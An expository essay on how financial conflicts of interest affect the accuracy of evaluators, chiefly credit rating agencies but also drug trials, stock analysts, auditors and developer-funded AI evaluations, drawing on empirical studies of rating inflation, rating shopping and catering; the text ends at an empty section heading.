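# Financial Conflicts of Interest and the Quality of Expert Evaluation

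## What a conflict of interest is and how its effect on accuracy can be measured

An evaluator has a financial conflict of interest when it gains or loses money depending on whether its verdict pleases someone. An evaluator is any person or body that judges something for people who cannot easily judge it themselves, such as an agency that grades bonds, a doctor who runs a drug trial, or an accountant who checks a company's books. Often the party being judged chooses or pays the evaluator, which makes that party the evaluator's client. Researchers in finance, medicine and accounting have long studied whether this arrangement makes verdicts worse. The same question now arises for tests of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because the companies that build them pay for some of the testing.

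A conflict of interest is a fact about someone's position and does not imply misconduct. In *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a text on medicine, a National Academies committee defined it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. In medicine, primary interests include the welfare of patients and the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, prestige and favours to friends. By this definition, a doctor who takes a company's fee has a conflict even if she reports her results honestly. The committee thought it reasonable for policies to concentrate on money because outsiders can count it and rules can limit it, not because it corrupts more than ambition does. It added that even small gifts may sway decisions and that people may not notice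 when they are being influenced.

People with conflicts of interest often object that they should be judged by their record or the quality of their work, not by their finances. The committee replied that a verdict usually rests on many small judgements, and outsiders can rarely infer a motive from them. Most people who depend on a verdict also lack the knowledge to check it, and experts who could check it may get the chance only after it has done harm. These problems apply to single cases, but with hundreds of verdicts researchers can check, without knowing anyone's motives, whether paid experts err differently from unpaid ones.

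### Who judges, who pays and who relies on the verdict

Credit rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's and Moody's judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and investors and regulators rely on their ratings. Under the issuer-pay model, the borrower pays for its own rating. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) sets out critics' argument that this distorts the agencies' incentives when fear of penalties or of losing their reputation is too weak to restrain them.

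In drug trials, investigators judge how well a medicine works against a placebo or a rival drug, and regulators, doctors and patients act on the results for years. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites an estimate that industry funds about 70% of trials.

Stock analysts at brokerage houses forecast companies' earnings and recommend that investors buy, hold or sell the shares. Their employers earn commissions when customers trade. Some of these brokerages belong to investment banks that also underwrite the same companies' securities, which means selling new shares or bonds for them (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007, *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*).

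Auditors check companies' accounts for shareholders and lenders, and in some countries they check factories' pollution for the regulator. The audited firm typically chooses and pays the auditor and receives the report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found this arrangement common to third-party auditing in many industries in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

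AI developers and some outside organisations test AI models. The results help developers make decisions about release and also inform regulators and the public. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a model at release. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations internally, and some outside testers received money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

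### Bias, noise and accuracy

Suppose an evaluator puts a number on something that has a true value, such as a company's earnings for the next quarter or the emissions from a chimney. The number has three parts:

verdict = truth + bias + noise

Bias is the average amount by which the verdicts err in one direction. Noise is the scatter of the verdicts around their own average, so over many verdicts it sums to zero. Accuracy is closeness to the truth, and it depends on both. The usual measure of inaccuracy is the mean squared error: take the gap between each verdict and the truth, square it, and average the squares. Since each gap equals bias plus noise, its square is bias² + 2 × bias × noise + noise². The middle term disappears in the averaging, because noise averages zero, and what remains is

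mean squared error = bias² + variance of the noise

where the variance is the average of the squared noise, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this equation both "completely trivial" and extremely important in his interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. He suspected that in many situations noise harms accuracy more than bias does. At one insurance company, executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10% when pricing the same case, but the actual figure was nearer 55%. An organisation can detect this noise by giving the same case to many people, even if it doesn't know the right price. Bias is harder to detect because that requires comparing judgments with the truth or some proxy for it.

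A biased evaluator can be more accurate than an unbiased one if his verdicts vary less. In an invented example, an outsider with no stake in the verdict has a bias of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, so her mean squared error is 0² + 3² = 9. A paid insider leans towards the client by 1 point but has a standard deviation of 2, so his mean squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. His bias would have to reach about 2.24, the square root of 5, for the two to be equally accurate.

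An insider's estimates might well have the smaller scatter, because insiders see more. *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* (Lim, 2001) models stock analysts who accept some bias to keep their access to a company's management, and finds that the forecast with the smallest expected error is an optimistic one. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes a similar trade-off for AI, where companies that assess their own systems have better access to the relevant material but may also be more forgiving. In both cases the gain comes from access, so payment improves accuracy only where it brings information that an unpaid evaluator could not get. An evaluator with the insider's access and no stake in the result would have a bias of 0, a standard deviation of 2 and an error of 4, which is lower than the error of either of the other evaluators.

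### When a reader can subtract the bias

A reader who knows that the insider always adds 1 point can subtract it, which cuts the error from 5 to 4. Hilary and Hsu (2013), in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, give a starker example. Analyst A's forecasts are always three cents below a company's actual earnings. Analyst B's are two cents too high half the time and two cents too low the other half. B is always closer and has no bias, but investors should prefer A, because adding three cents to A's forecast gives the exact figure and no fixed adjustment does the same for B's.

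Investors appear to make this correction. In forecasts from 1994 to 2006, Hilary and Hsu found that analysts with steadier errors moved share prices more, and that this effect was two to four times as large as the effect of accuracy as usually measured. Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Management Forecast Consistency*, found the same pattern in forecasts by companies' own managers. The result depends on sophisticated readers, however. Steadiness mattered more where institutions such as funds held more of the shares, and plain accuracy mattered more where less expert investors did. Someone who takes a verdict at face value is misled by its full bias, even if that bias is constant.

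The correction also fails when the bias varies from client to client. Suppose the insider adds nothing for half his clients and 6 points for the other half, perhaps because the second half pay more. His average bias is 3. A reader who knows only that average and subtracts it will end up 3 points too low for the first half and 3 points too high for the second. This adds 9 to the insider's original variance of 4, for an error of 13, so the outsider, with an error of 9, is now more accurate. If the bias were always 3, subtracting it would remove it completely. As Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues explain, the same is true of company reports in accounting theory. Investors who are unsure what a manager stands to gain cannot work out how far the manager has slanted the figures, so the slant reaches them as noise. Readers therefore need to know the size of the incentive in each case, because a general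 warning that evaluators tend to be generous doesn't tell them how much to correct.

A pass mark can cause another kind of error, which a regulator cannot correct afterwards. Imagine a pollution limit of 100 and three factories that emit 90, 105 and 130. One auditor subtracts 10 from every reading and reports 80, 95 and 120. A regulator who knows this can add the 10 back and recover all three figures. A second auditor reports accurately on the clean factory but writes 98 for any factory over the limit, which gives 90, 98 and 98. His reports are on average 13 points too low, but adding 13 to each would put the clean factory over the limit at 103 and still not show which of the other two exceeded it by more. Duflo and colleagues found that real auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat behaved much like the second one when they checked audit reports that clustered just under the legal limit.

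Even the first auditor is a problem if the regulator sees only "pass", since the factories at 90 and 105 both receive it. The regulator then has to correct for the 10-point discount in advance. If it expects the discount, it can tell that auditor to apply a limit of 90.

### Why raw comparisons mislead

The obvious way to look for an effect of payment is to compare the average verdict of paid evaluators with that of unpaid ones. The model shows what such a comparison picks up:

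gap in average verdicts = gap in average truth + gap in average bias

If paid evaluators happen to judge better products, their verdicts will be higher even when nobody shades anything. This is the selection problem.

Some of this selection comes from the firms that pay. A company that funds drug trials tends to fund trials of drugs it expects to work, and it can choose a weak rival for the comparison. In trials of psychiatric drugs, Oostrom found that manufacturers tested more effective drugs and chose less effective ones to compare them with. A raw comparison of trials by funder therefore mixes the sponsor's influence with the quality of the drugs. Selection can also hide an effect. If the firms most willing to pay had the weakest products, generous verdicts could raise those products' ratings only to the average, leaving no raw gap.

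Evaluators also choose what to evaluate. McNichols and O'Brien, in research summarised by Stanford University, found that stock analysts start covering companies when their information is favourable and stop when it turns unfavourable, so their last published report seldom includes the bad news. The companies they had just added earned higher returns on equity than those they already followed, which suggests that the analysts' good opinion had some basis. An investment bank that agrees to sell a company's shares presumably thinks well of the company too, and an analyst's enthusiasm may have led the bank to seek the business. A favourable report on a client may therefore reflect an opinion the analyst held before the client paid the bank.

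Selection of this sort can produce errors without any dishonesty. Suppose an analyst makes honest estimates for a hundred companies and then covers the twenty she rates highest. Some of the twenty are good companies, but others made the list because she overestimated them by chance, so her published forecasts will be too high on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. It appears as bias in the model even though the money did not cause it. Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out that deliberate and unintended bias need different remedies. Fines and a wall between research and banking might restrain analysts who distort their views on purpose, but analysts who fool themselves need help spotting the error.

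Malmendier and Shanthikumar distinguished sincere overoptimism from deliberate slanting by comparing what the same analyst tells different audiences. A sincerely overoptimistic analyst should be too positive both in recommendations, which small investors follow, and in earnings forecasts, which large investors use. An analyst who slants on purpose has reason to do it mainly where the audience is least likely to notice.

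### Designs that isolate the effect of payment

Researchers have several ways to keep real differences between the things being evaluated from distorting the comparison. The most direct is to compare evaluations of the same thing funded by different parties. If two parties with opposite interests each fund a trial of the same pair of drugs, the true difference between the drugs is the same in both trials, so something else must explain a consistent gap in the results. That could be timing rather than funding. Sponsors might run their trials early in a drug's life, when its results happen to look unusually good, and later trials by others would then show weaker results even if funding had no influence. Oostrom therefore controlled for the time since a drug's approval.

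Researchers can also compare an evaluator's verdicts before and after a change in who pays it, since the evaluator keeps the same methods and habits. Other conditions may change over the same period, so a good study also follows an evaluator whose funding did not change at that time. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Standard & Poor's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds around 1974, when Standard & Poor's began to charge borrowers instead of investors. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both agencies alike, but not the effect of an event that influenced only one of them at the time of the switch.

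Random assignment prevents selection from biasing the comparison. When a lottery decides which firms may choose and pay their own evaluator and which must accept one that somebody else appoints and pays, the two groups will be similar on average, even in ways researchers haven't thought to measure. This requires an authority willing to run the lottery, as the pollution regulator in Gujarat was for Duflo and colleagues. An experiment may also change several rules at once, in which case it can measure their combined effect but not the effect of each rule.

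None of these comparisons shows by itself which verdict was right. If one agency grades a bond higher than another, the first may be too generous or the second too harsh. To find out, researchers need the truth or a later outcome, such as whether the borrower defaulted, what the company earned, or the result of an independent repeat measurement (a backcheck) at the factory. They can then estimate bias and noise separately, and so measure accuracy.

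Checking evaluations against outcomes has limits. Outcomes can take years to arrive. A single default is weak evidence against a rating that implied a low probability of default, so the test needs many bonds. Some evaluations also change the outcome they predict, since a poor rating can raise a borrower's interest costs and make default more likely.

The choice of measure can reverse what a study appears to show. Jiang and colleagues found that Standard & Poor's ratings rose once borrowers paid for them, which looks like bias in the borrowers' favor. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) instead compares ratings with later defaults, and reports that agencies paid by borrowers became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies paid by investors.

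## How the wish to keep a client affects credit ratings

A rating agency that downgrades a borrower may lose the borrower's business. If it gives a flattering rating instead, it keeps the fees but takes a risk. The borrower may default and investors may conclude that the agency shaded the rating, in which case the agency could lose other clients and have to pay damages or fines. An agency that cared only about money would therefore rate honestly when

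future fees at risk < chance of detection × (loss of reputation + legal costs)

Suppose a client's future fees are worth $2 million and being caught inflating its rating would cost the agency $50 million. An honest rating that loses the client is more profitable if the chance of detection is above 4%. If the chance is only 1%, an inflated rating has an expected cost of $500,000 and keeps $2 million in fees. The incentive can matter even if nobody at the agency does this calculation, because managers who promote analysts for keeping clients would produce the same result. This reasoning predicts that ratings will be more inflated for clients who bring in more money or care more about the rating, and most inflated where errors are hard to prove.

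Errors in ratings are usually hard to prove, since a single default is weak evidence. An agency's incentive to flatter its clients also changes with the economy. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, point out that the value of an agency's reputation depends partly on its fee income and how often borrowers default. In a boom, the agency has more fees to lose and few borrowers default, so a flattering rating earns more and is less likely to be detected.

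The agencies have long replied that their reputation is too valuable to risk. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) found in a formal model that this holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. Suppose an agency earns $100 million a year. Strict ratings would cost it all its complex-product business, while lax ratings carry a 30% chance of a scandal that would cost it all its income, an expected loss of $30 million. The agency would stay strict if it earned $10 million from complex products, but not if it earned $90 million from them.

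The model also implies that once complex products are a major source of income, an agency with a good enough reputation always inflates its ratings. This is probably because borrowers will pay more for a high rating from an agency that investors trust, so that agency gains more by selling one.

### What happened when Standard & Poor's began to charge borrowers

Moody's began to charge borrowers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in July 1974. Jiang and colleagues studied bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's charged borrowers throughout those years, so its ratings provide a steady benchmark for Standard & Poor's ratings before and after the change.

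Before the switch, Standard & Poor's rated the same bond lower than Moody's did, on average. Afterwards the gap disappeared. Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category, say from A to AA, and the rest had not changed. The rise cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the borrower $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

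Standard & Poor's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, as the inequality predicts. Jiang and colleagues identified these bonds by higher expected fees or lower credit quality, reasoning that weaker borrowers had more to gain from a better rating. An unrelated change of standards at Standard & Poor's could also have closed the gap, but it should have raised ratings across the board.

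### Whether the higher ratings were less accurate

Higher ratings need not be less accurate, and *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues that the new ones were better informed. A borrower that has a contract with an agency should be more willing to share private information with it. Consistent with this, more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher later profits for the borrower. Where the ratings of issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies differed, dealers also quoted a narrower gap between their buying and selling prices for the bonds. Dealers tend to widen that gap when they fear that other traders know more than they do, so a narrower gap suggests that the ratings gave the market new information. The most direct evidence is still that the new ratings predicted defaults better.

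Both studies can be right, because one measures the average level of the ratings and the other measures how well they predict. Suppose that before 1974 Standard & Poor's ratings had no bias and their errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 categories, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A new bias of 0.2 categories would add only 0.04. To offset that, the standard deviation would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.46, which even a modest amount of private information could achieve.

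Private information explains the better predictions more easily than the higher ratings. What an agency learns from a borrower should be bad news about as often as good news, so it shouldn't raise ratings on average. But Standard & Poor's may previously have given lower ratings to companies it knew little about, in which case the rise corrected an old bias. Or borrowers may have passed on mostly good news. Cole and Cooley, in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, show in a model that an issuer-pay system is efficient if the agency can force borrowers to disclose what they know, but that the information is systematically distorted if it can't. Either explanation might fit the rise among weaker borrowers, about whom there was more to learn, but neither explains very well why ratings also rose for bonds with higher expected fees.

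Most plausibly, payment biased some ratings upwards, but the access that came with it removed more error than the bias added. Investors as a group could then have predicted defaults better and still charged the favoured borrowers too little interest. If so, fees that bring no further access should make ratings less accurate.

Evidence from India fits that prediction. Since 2010, India's securities regulator has required rating agencies to disclose which rated borrowers also buy other services from them, such as risk-management advice. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same borrower in the same year. Agencies that also sold the borrower consulting rated it, on average, 0.3 notches higher than agencies that did not, where a notch is the smallest step on the scale, such as from A to A+. The difference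 grew with the amount the borrower paid.

Most of the ratings gap between borrowers that buy consulting and those that don't comes from other differences between the firms rather than from consulting fees. In the 2015 draft of their paper, Baghai and Becker report that borrowers that bought consulting had ratings about three notches better than other firms, after allowing for industry. The gap fell to 0.3 notches when they compared different agencies' ratings of the same borrower.

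The higher ratings were also less deserved. Among borrowers with the same rating, those that bought consulting were more likely to default within a year. In the draft, the difference is about one percentage point, against an average default rate of 3.8%. If consulting had revealed hidden strengths or made the borrowers safer, they should have defaulted less often. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because a default is not specific to one agency, so the test has to compare different borrowers. Baghai and Becker also cannot rule out that borrowers buy consulting from whichever agency already underestimates their risk, though they find this implausible.

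The Indian result is consistent with the one from the 1970s. When Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers for ratings, it gained a new relationship with them and probably new information. Borrowers were already paying the Indian agencies for ratings, so consulting contracts put more fees at risk but may not have given the agencies much more information.

### Loans whose interest depends on the rating

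Another way to test the inequality is to keep the payer the same and look at how much the client would mind a downgrade. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana studied loans whose contracts tie the interest rate to the borrower's credit rating. Walt Disney had a $2.25 billion credit line of this kind in 2005. Its interest rate was the same at A+ and A, so a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing. A further downgrade to A- would have raised the rate by 0.01 percentage points, costing Disney up to $225,000 a year.

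The sample contains 1,988 loans to 510 borrowers between 2000 and 2016. In an average quarter, the chance that an agency would downgrade a borrower was about 2.6%. When the cost of a one-notch downgrade was one standard deviation (about 0.12 percentage points of interest) higher, the chance fell by 0.67 percentage points, a reduction of 26%. Downgrades also came later, by about 155 days.

Rating shopping could produce a similar result without any favouritism. A borrower that approaches several agencies and hires the most generous one will tend to get a rating that is too high, even if every agency is honest, because the borrower has picked out an error in its own favour. But that happens when the borrower chooses the agency, and Herpfer and Maturana looked at what the agency did afterwards. They compared each borrower with itself at different times, and also compared different quarters of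 the same loan. The cost of the next downgrade changes as a borrower moves through the schedule, as Disney's example shows, even though the contract stays the same. Within single loans the effect was larger, at 1.43 percentage points.

Selection could still matter if managers who expected good news chose loans with steep penalties. Their companies would then have had fewer downgrades because they were doing well. Such inside knowledge goes out of date, so if it explained the effect, the effect should be concentrated soon after the loan begins. Herpfer and Maturana dropped the first two years of every loan and found essentially the same effect. Companies with steeper penalties also did not later outperform the others.

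Borrowers with more to lose from a downgrade might also hide bad news from the agency. To test this, Herpfer and Maturana used the collapse in commodity prices between mid-2014 and the end of 2015, when a broad commodity index fell by half and oil and mining companies were visibly in trouble. Agencies still concentrated their downgrades on the companies for which a downgrade cost less. But there were only 16 downgrades in the affected industries, so this test is weaker evidence than the others.

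An agency might also avoid a downgrade because higher interest payments make the borrower more likely to default, but this explanation is doubtful. The median cost of a downgrade was $520,000 a year, and the average loan was $914 million, so the extra interest would rarely decide whether a company survived. Agencies were also more reluctant to downgrade clients who were likely to be more profitable for them, which suggests that they were protecting their fees. But that evidence is mixed. One measure of profitability was whether the borrower had a low credit rating, which is also a sign of fragility. The other was how much the borrower had recently borrowed, and its effect was no longer statistically significant when the comparison was within single loans.

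If agencies delay deserved downgrades, companies for which a downgrade would be costly should be riskier than others with the same rating. A standard estimate in Herpfer and Maturana's study suggested that these companies were closer to default, but the difference was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that ratings are biased than that they have become worse at predicting default.

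Some lenders appear to allow for the bias. Banks initially charged more for loans with steeper penalties, by about 6% of the usual interest margin for each standard deviation increase in steepness. This would make sense if banks knew that the agencies would be slow to trigger the penalties meant to protect lenders. About a year later, after banks had sold many of these loans to other investors, the extra return had shrunk. The buyers seem to have allowed for the bias less than the banks did. Prices were available for only 75 loans, so this part of the study is mostly descriptive.

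In February 2015, Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle the US government's claims about its ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and renewed its commitment to rating quality. In principle, this changed its incentives, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that it became less reluctant to make costly downgrades. Their data cover only seven quarters after that settlement and end before Moody's settled for $864 million in January 2017, so the study could have missed a modest or slow improvement. But the reluctance had also remained largely stable after 2008, when both agencies had good reason to fear lawsuits.

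A large penalty has little effect if the chance of detection is small. The government's case concerned mortgage securities, many of which failed publicly at the same time. When an agency downgrades an ordinary company five months late, the delay looks like caution, and it would be hard to prove otherwise in court.

### Whether investors would be better clients

If borrowers' fees distort ratings, one remedy is to have investors pay, as they did before the 1970s and still do at a few agencies. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which sells its ratings to subscribers. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to identify companies at risk of default. Moody's deliberately avoids frequent changes, but this policy did not fully explain the delay. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies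 from safest to riskiest.

Comparing one pair of agencies can't isolate the effect of who pays, because agencies also differ in other ways. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three agencies that borrowers pay, and found that neither way of paying produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. Standard & Poor's was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and its accuracy was similar or lower. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often, but it also reversed them more often, so some of its updates were false alarms.

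Skill may explain part of the difference between agencies with the same incentives. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) argues that Standard & Poor's kept its ratings of subprime mortgage securities too high even after mid-2007, when almost nobody was issuing new ones and there were few new fees to win. He concludes that the agency had lost the ability to judge credit risk after decades of not needing it. Embarrassment or fear of lawsuits could also have slowed the downgrades, so his example doesn't prove that the agency lacked skill. But it suggests that removing a bad incentive may not improve ratings quickly if that incentive has already weakened the agency's expertise.

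Investor-paid agencies may do more good by competing with issuer-paid agencies than by replacing them. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating* (Xia, 2014) compared Standard & Poor's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Afterwards, Standard & Poor's responded more to changes in the company's credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Xia attributes this to greater concern for its reputation. In terms of the inequality, a rival that doesn't depend on the borrower makes a flattering rating easier to detect. But if the borrower also pays the rival, it can take its business there, and Xia notes that earlier research found lower rating quality after such an agency entered the market.

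*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* finds that managers voluntarily published more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their companies, especially where the agencies that borrowers pay tended to inflate their ratings. An outside rating therefore seems to make both hiding information and inflating ratings less worthwhile.

Investors, however, also have a stake in the ratings. An investor with a long position gains when a company's securities rise in value and so would like a high rating, while one with a short position gains when they fall and would like a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an experiment by Tang, Peytcheva and Li in which graduate business students acted as rating analysts. The researchers gave the students the output of a credit model and told them which position an important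 client held. The students gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower ones when the client was short. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were more sophisticated, perhaps because the students expected closer scrutiny. The students had no careers or fees at stake, so the result shows that the direction of the bias is plausible but is weak evidence of its size in practice.

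Rating agencies sometimes know what their clients hold. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely telling it that the agency did not know whether its subscribers were long or short. In at least three instances, the founder, who was also the main analyst, had received this information. The agency therefore had the opportunity to favour clients, but this does not show that it did so.

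The evidence that owners' investments matter is stronger. Two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's was more favourable than Standard & Poor's towards companies in which these shareholders had important investments. The difference was greater where the investments were larger and longer-standing. A typical subscriber would probably have less influence, because owners have more power over an agency.

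Pressure from investors can also be harder to correct for than pressure from borrowers. Almost every borrower wants a higher rating, so readers know which way to adjust. What investors want depends on what they hold. Their wishes may largely cancel out if an agency has many subscribers with opposing positions. But if it depends on a few large subscribers, its ratings can be too high for one company and too low for the next, so readers cannot apply the same correction to all of them.

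Investor-pay also has a commercial weakness, because once some investors have bought a rating, others can learn it from them or infer it from their trades without paying. Cole and Cooley show that this free-riding leads to too little information, although investor-pay would be efficient if agencies could prevent it. In *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, Bongaerts (2019) models competition between issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies. The investor-paid agency produces more accurate ratings but does not take over the market, partly because of free-riding.

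Regulation can also give investors a reason to want inflated ratings. When rules let a bank or an insurer hold less capital against highly rated bonds, it benefits from a high rating even if it suspects that the rating is wrong. Cole and Cooley argue that such rules have probably distorted ratings more than who pays for them has. Regulated investors would still have this reason to prefer a generous agency if they paid for ratings themselves.

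## How choosing among evaluators inflates verdicts

Rating shopping, in which a client asks several evaluators for a verdict and uses only the most favourable, inflates the result even when the evaluators are honest. Their errors no longer cancel out once the client has discarded the low verdicts. This differs from the case of an agency that overrates a borrower to keep its fees, where the agency has compromised its own judgement.

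### How far the best verdict overstates the truth

Suppose each verdict is the truth plus noise, and the noise follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluators' errors are independent of each other. With two verdicts, the higher one equals their average plus half the gap between them. Their average has no bias, so all the inflation comes from the gap. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2, and the average absolute size of a normal variable with mean 0 is its standard deviation times √(2/π). Therefore

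expected inflation = ½ × √2 × √(2/π) = 1/√π ≈ 0.56

The same reasoning gives 0.85 for the best of three verdicts and 1.16 for the best of five. Each extra verdict adds less than the one before because it is less likely to beat all the earlier ones, and the fifth has only a one-in-five chance of doing so.

| Verdicts sought | Average inflation of the best one | Mean squared error at face value | Mean squared error after subtracting the inflation | Mean squared error of the average of all verdicts |
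|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.28 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.80 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Choosing the higher of two evaluators' verdicts creates an upward bias but leaves the mean squared error unchanged, because the higher verdict varies less than a single verdict does. With three or more evaluators to choose from, a reader who takes the chosen verdict at face value is worse off than with one evaluator and no choice.

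A reader who knows how many evaluators the client asked can correct for the inflation. If the client asked five, subtracting 1.16 gives a more accurate figure than a single verdict would have given, though a less accurate one than the average of all five. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) cites theoretical work by Sangiorgi and Spatt, which similarly concludes that shopping for bond ratings does no harm if issuers must disclose every rating they asked for.

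Without disclosure, the correction can fail, as it does for any bias that varies from client to client. If half of all clients ask one evaluator and the other half ask five, subtracting the average inflation of 0.58 from every verdict gives a mean squared error of about 1.06, slightly higher than if nobody had shopped.

A pass mark makes shopping among evaluators especially valuable to weak clients. If a product's true quality is one standard deviation below the mark, a single evaluator passes it by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one evaluator passes it is 40% with three evaluators and 58% with five.

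These figures assume that the evaluators' errors are independent, so they often overstate the inflation. Evaluators who use the same data tend to make the same mistakes, and a client choosing among them gains nothing from an error they all share. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is half as large. The inflation depends on how much the evaluators disagree, and the same is true when an AI developer tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score.

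### Complex products and trusting buyers

Borrowers have been able to shop among rating agencies since they began paying for ratings in the 1970s, but Skreta and Veldkamp argued in 2009 that this mattered little until securities became complex. Agencies rate a simple bond nearly the same, so a second rating is seldom worth paying for. They disagree more about a complex security, so the gain from picking the highest rating is proportionally larger.

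For example, suppose a second rating costs $500,000 and each extra notch is worth $2 million to the issuer. If the agencies' errors have a standard deviation of a tenth of a notch, choosing the better of two ratings gains the issuer about $113,000 on average, so a second rating isn't worth buying. If the standard deviation is a full notch, the average gain is $1.13 million and shopping for ratings is profitable. Published ratings then become inflated even though no agency has changed its standards.

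Shopping for a rating is profitable only if somebody believes the rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) therefore includes investors who take ratings at face value, along with agencies that may understate risk to attract business. The more of these trusting investors there are, the more an issuer gains from a flattering rating and the more it will pay for one.

In the model in *The Credit Ratings Game*, competition between rating agencies can make matters worse. An issuer that dislikes a lone agency's rating can only go unrated, but with two agencies it can publish the better rating, or buy both when both are good. The paper's 2009 version proposes two rules to be used together. Issuers would pay before the agency proposes a rating, so the fee would not depend on the result, and every rating would be made public, so issuers could not hide the bad ones.

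### When the evaluator bends its method

Under pure shopping, an agency keeps its standards and loses the clients who dislike the result. But it can instead relax its standards to win them back, which Griffin and colleagues call catering. The way agencies charge encourages catering. According to a US regulator's report quoted in *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015), an agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes received a smaller sum for the analysis otherwise.

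Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed a team rating complex securities at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis that bankers could easily take a deal elsewhere if one agency refused it, Griffin and colleagues report. While he ran the team, he managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal, and the banker then got the two AAA ratings he wanted with another agency's help.

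Catering depends on shopping, since an agency has no reason to relax its standards for a client who can't go elsewhere. But the two need different remedies. Publishing every rating solves the problem if agencies are honest and issuers hide bad ratings. If all the agencies have relaxed their standards, however, readers will see several high ratings and may take their agreement as confirmation.

### Securities built from pooled loans

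The best evidence on catering comes from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), the securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds financed by several layers of debt, called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche can earn a AAA rating even when the pool is risky. If a rating agency's model predicts that the pool will lose at most 30% in an extreme scenario, the top 70% of the debt qualifies for AAA.

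In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) count more than 2,000 downgrades of these and similar securities in November 2007 alone, and more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA-rated securities during the crisis. CDOs built from other asset-backed securities accounted for 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide, according to the paper's published version (2010).

Widespread failure of ratings doesn't prove bias, because an agency can honestly misjudge house prices. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, avoided this problem by comparing one large agency's ratings of 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 with the output of the agency's own model. In the 2009 version of their paper, an average of 63.4% of each CDO qualified for AAA under the model, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%. The difference was 12.1 percentage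 points overall and 18.2 points for CDOs issued in 2007.

The agency increased the AAA share most for the weakest deals. In the fifth of CDOs with the least favourable model results, the model supported a AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth with the most favourable results, the agency added almost nothing. AAA tranches therefore ended up similar in size although the pools behind them differed greatly.

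Agencies say their committees consider factors a model leaves out, such as the skill of the CDO's manager or insurance against losses, but these factors explained very little of the adjustments. CDOs that received larger adjustments also suffered more severe downgrades, whereas they should have held up at least as well as the rest if the adjustments had reflected good judgement. By July 2009, only 36.9% of the sample's original AAA ratings were intact.

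Griffin and Tang also found that the agency had not applied its published standard for defaults. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA, the next category down. Together, the two departures left the average AAA tranche with the protection against losses that the agency's rules required for BBB, the lowest investment-grade category. The 2009 version of the paper estimates the effect on prices at about $94 million per CDO.

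### Telling shopping from catering

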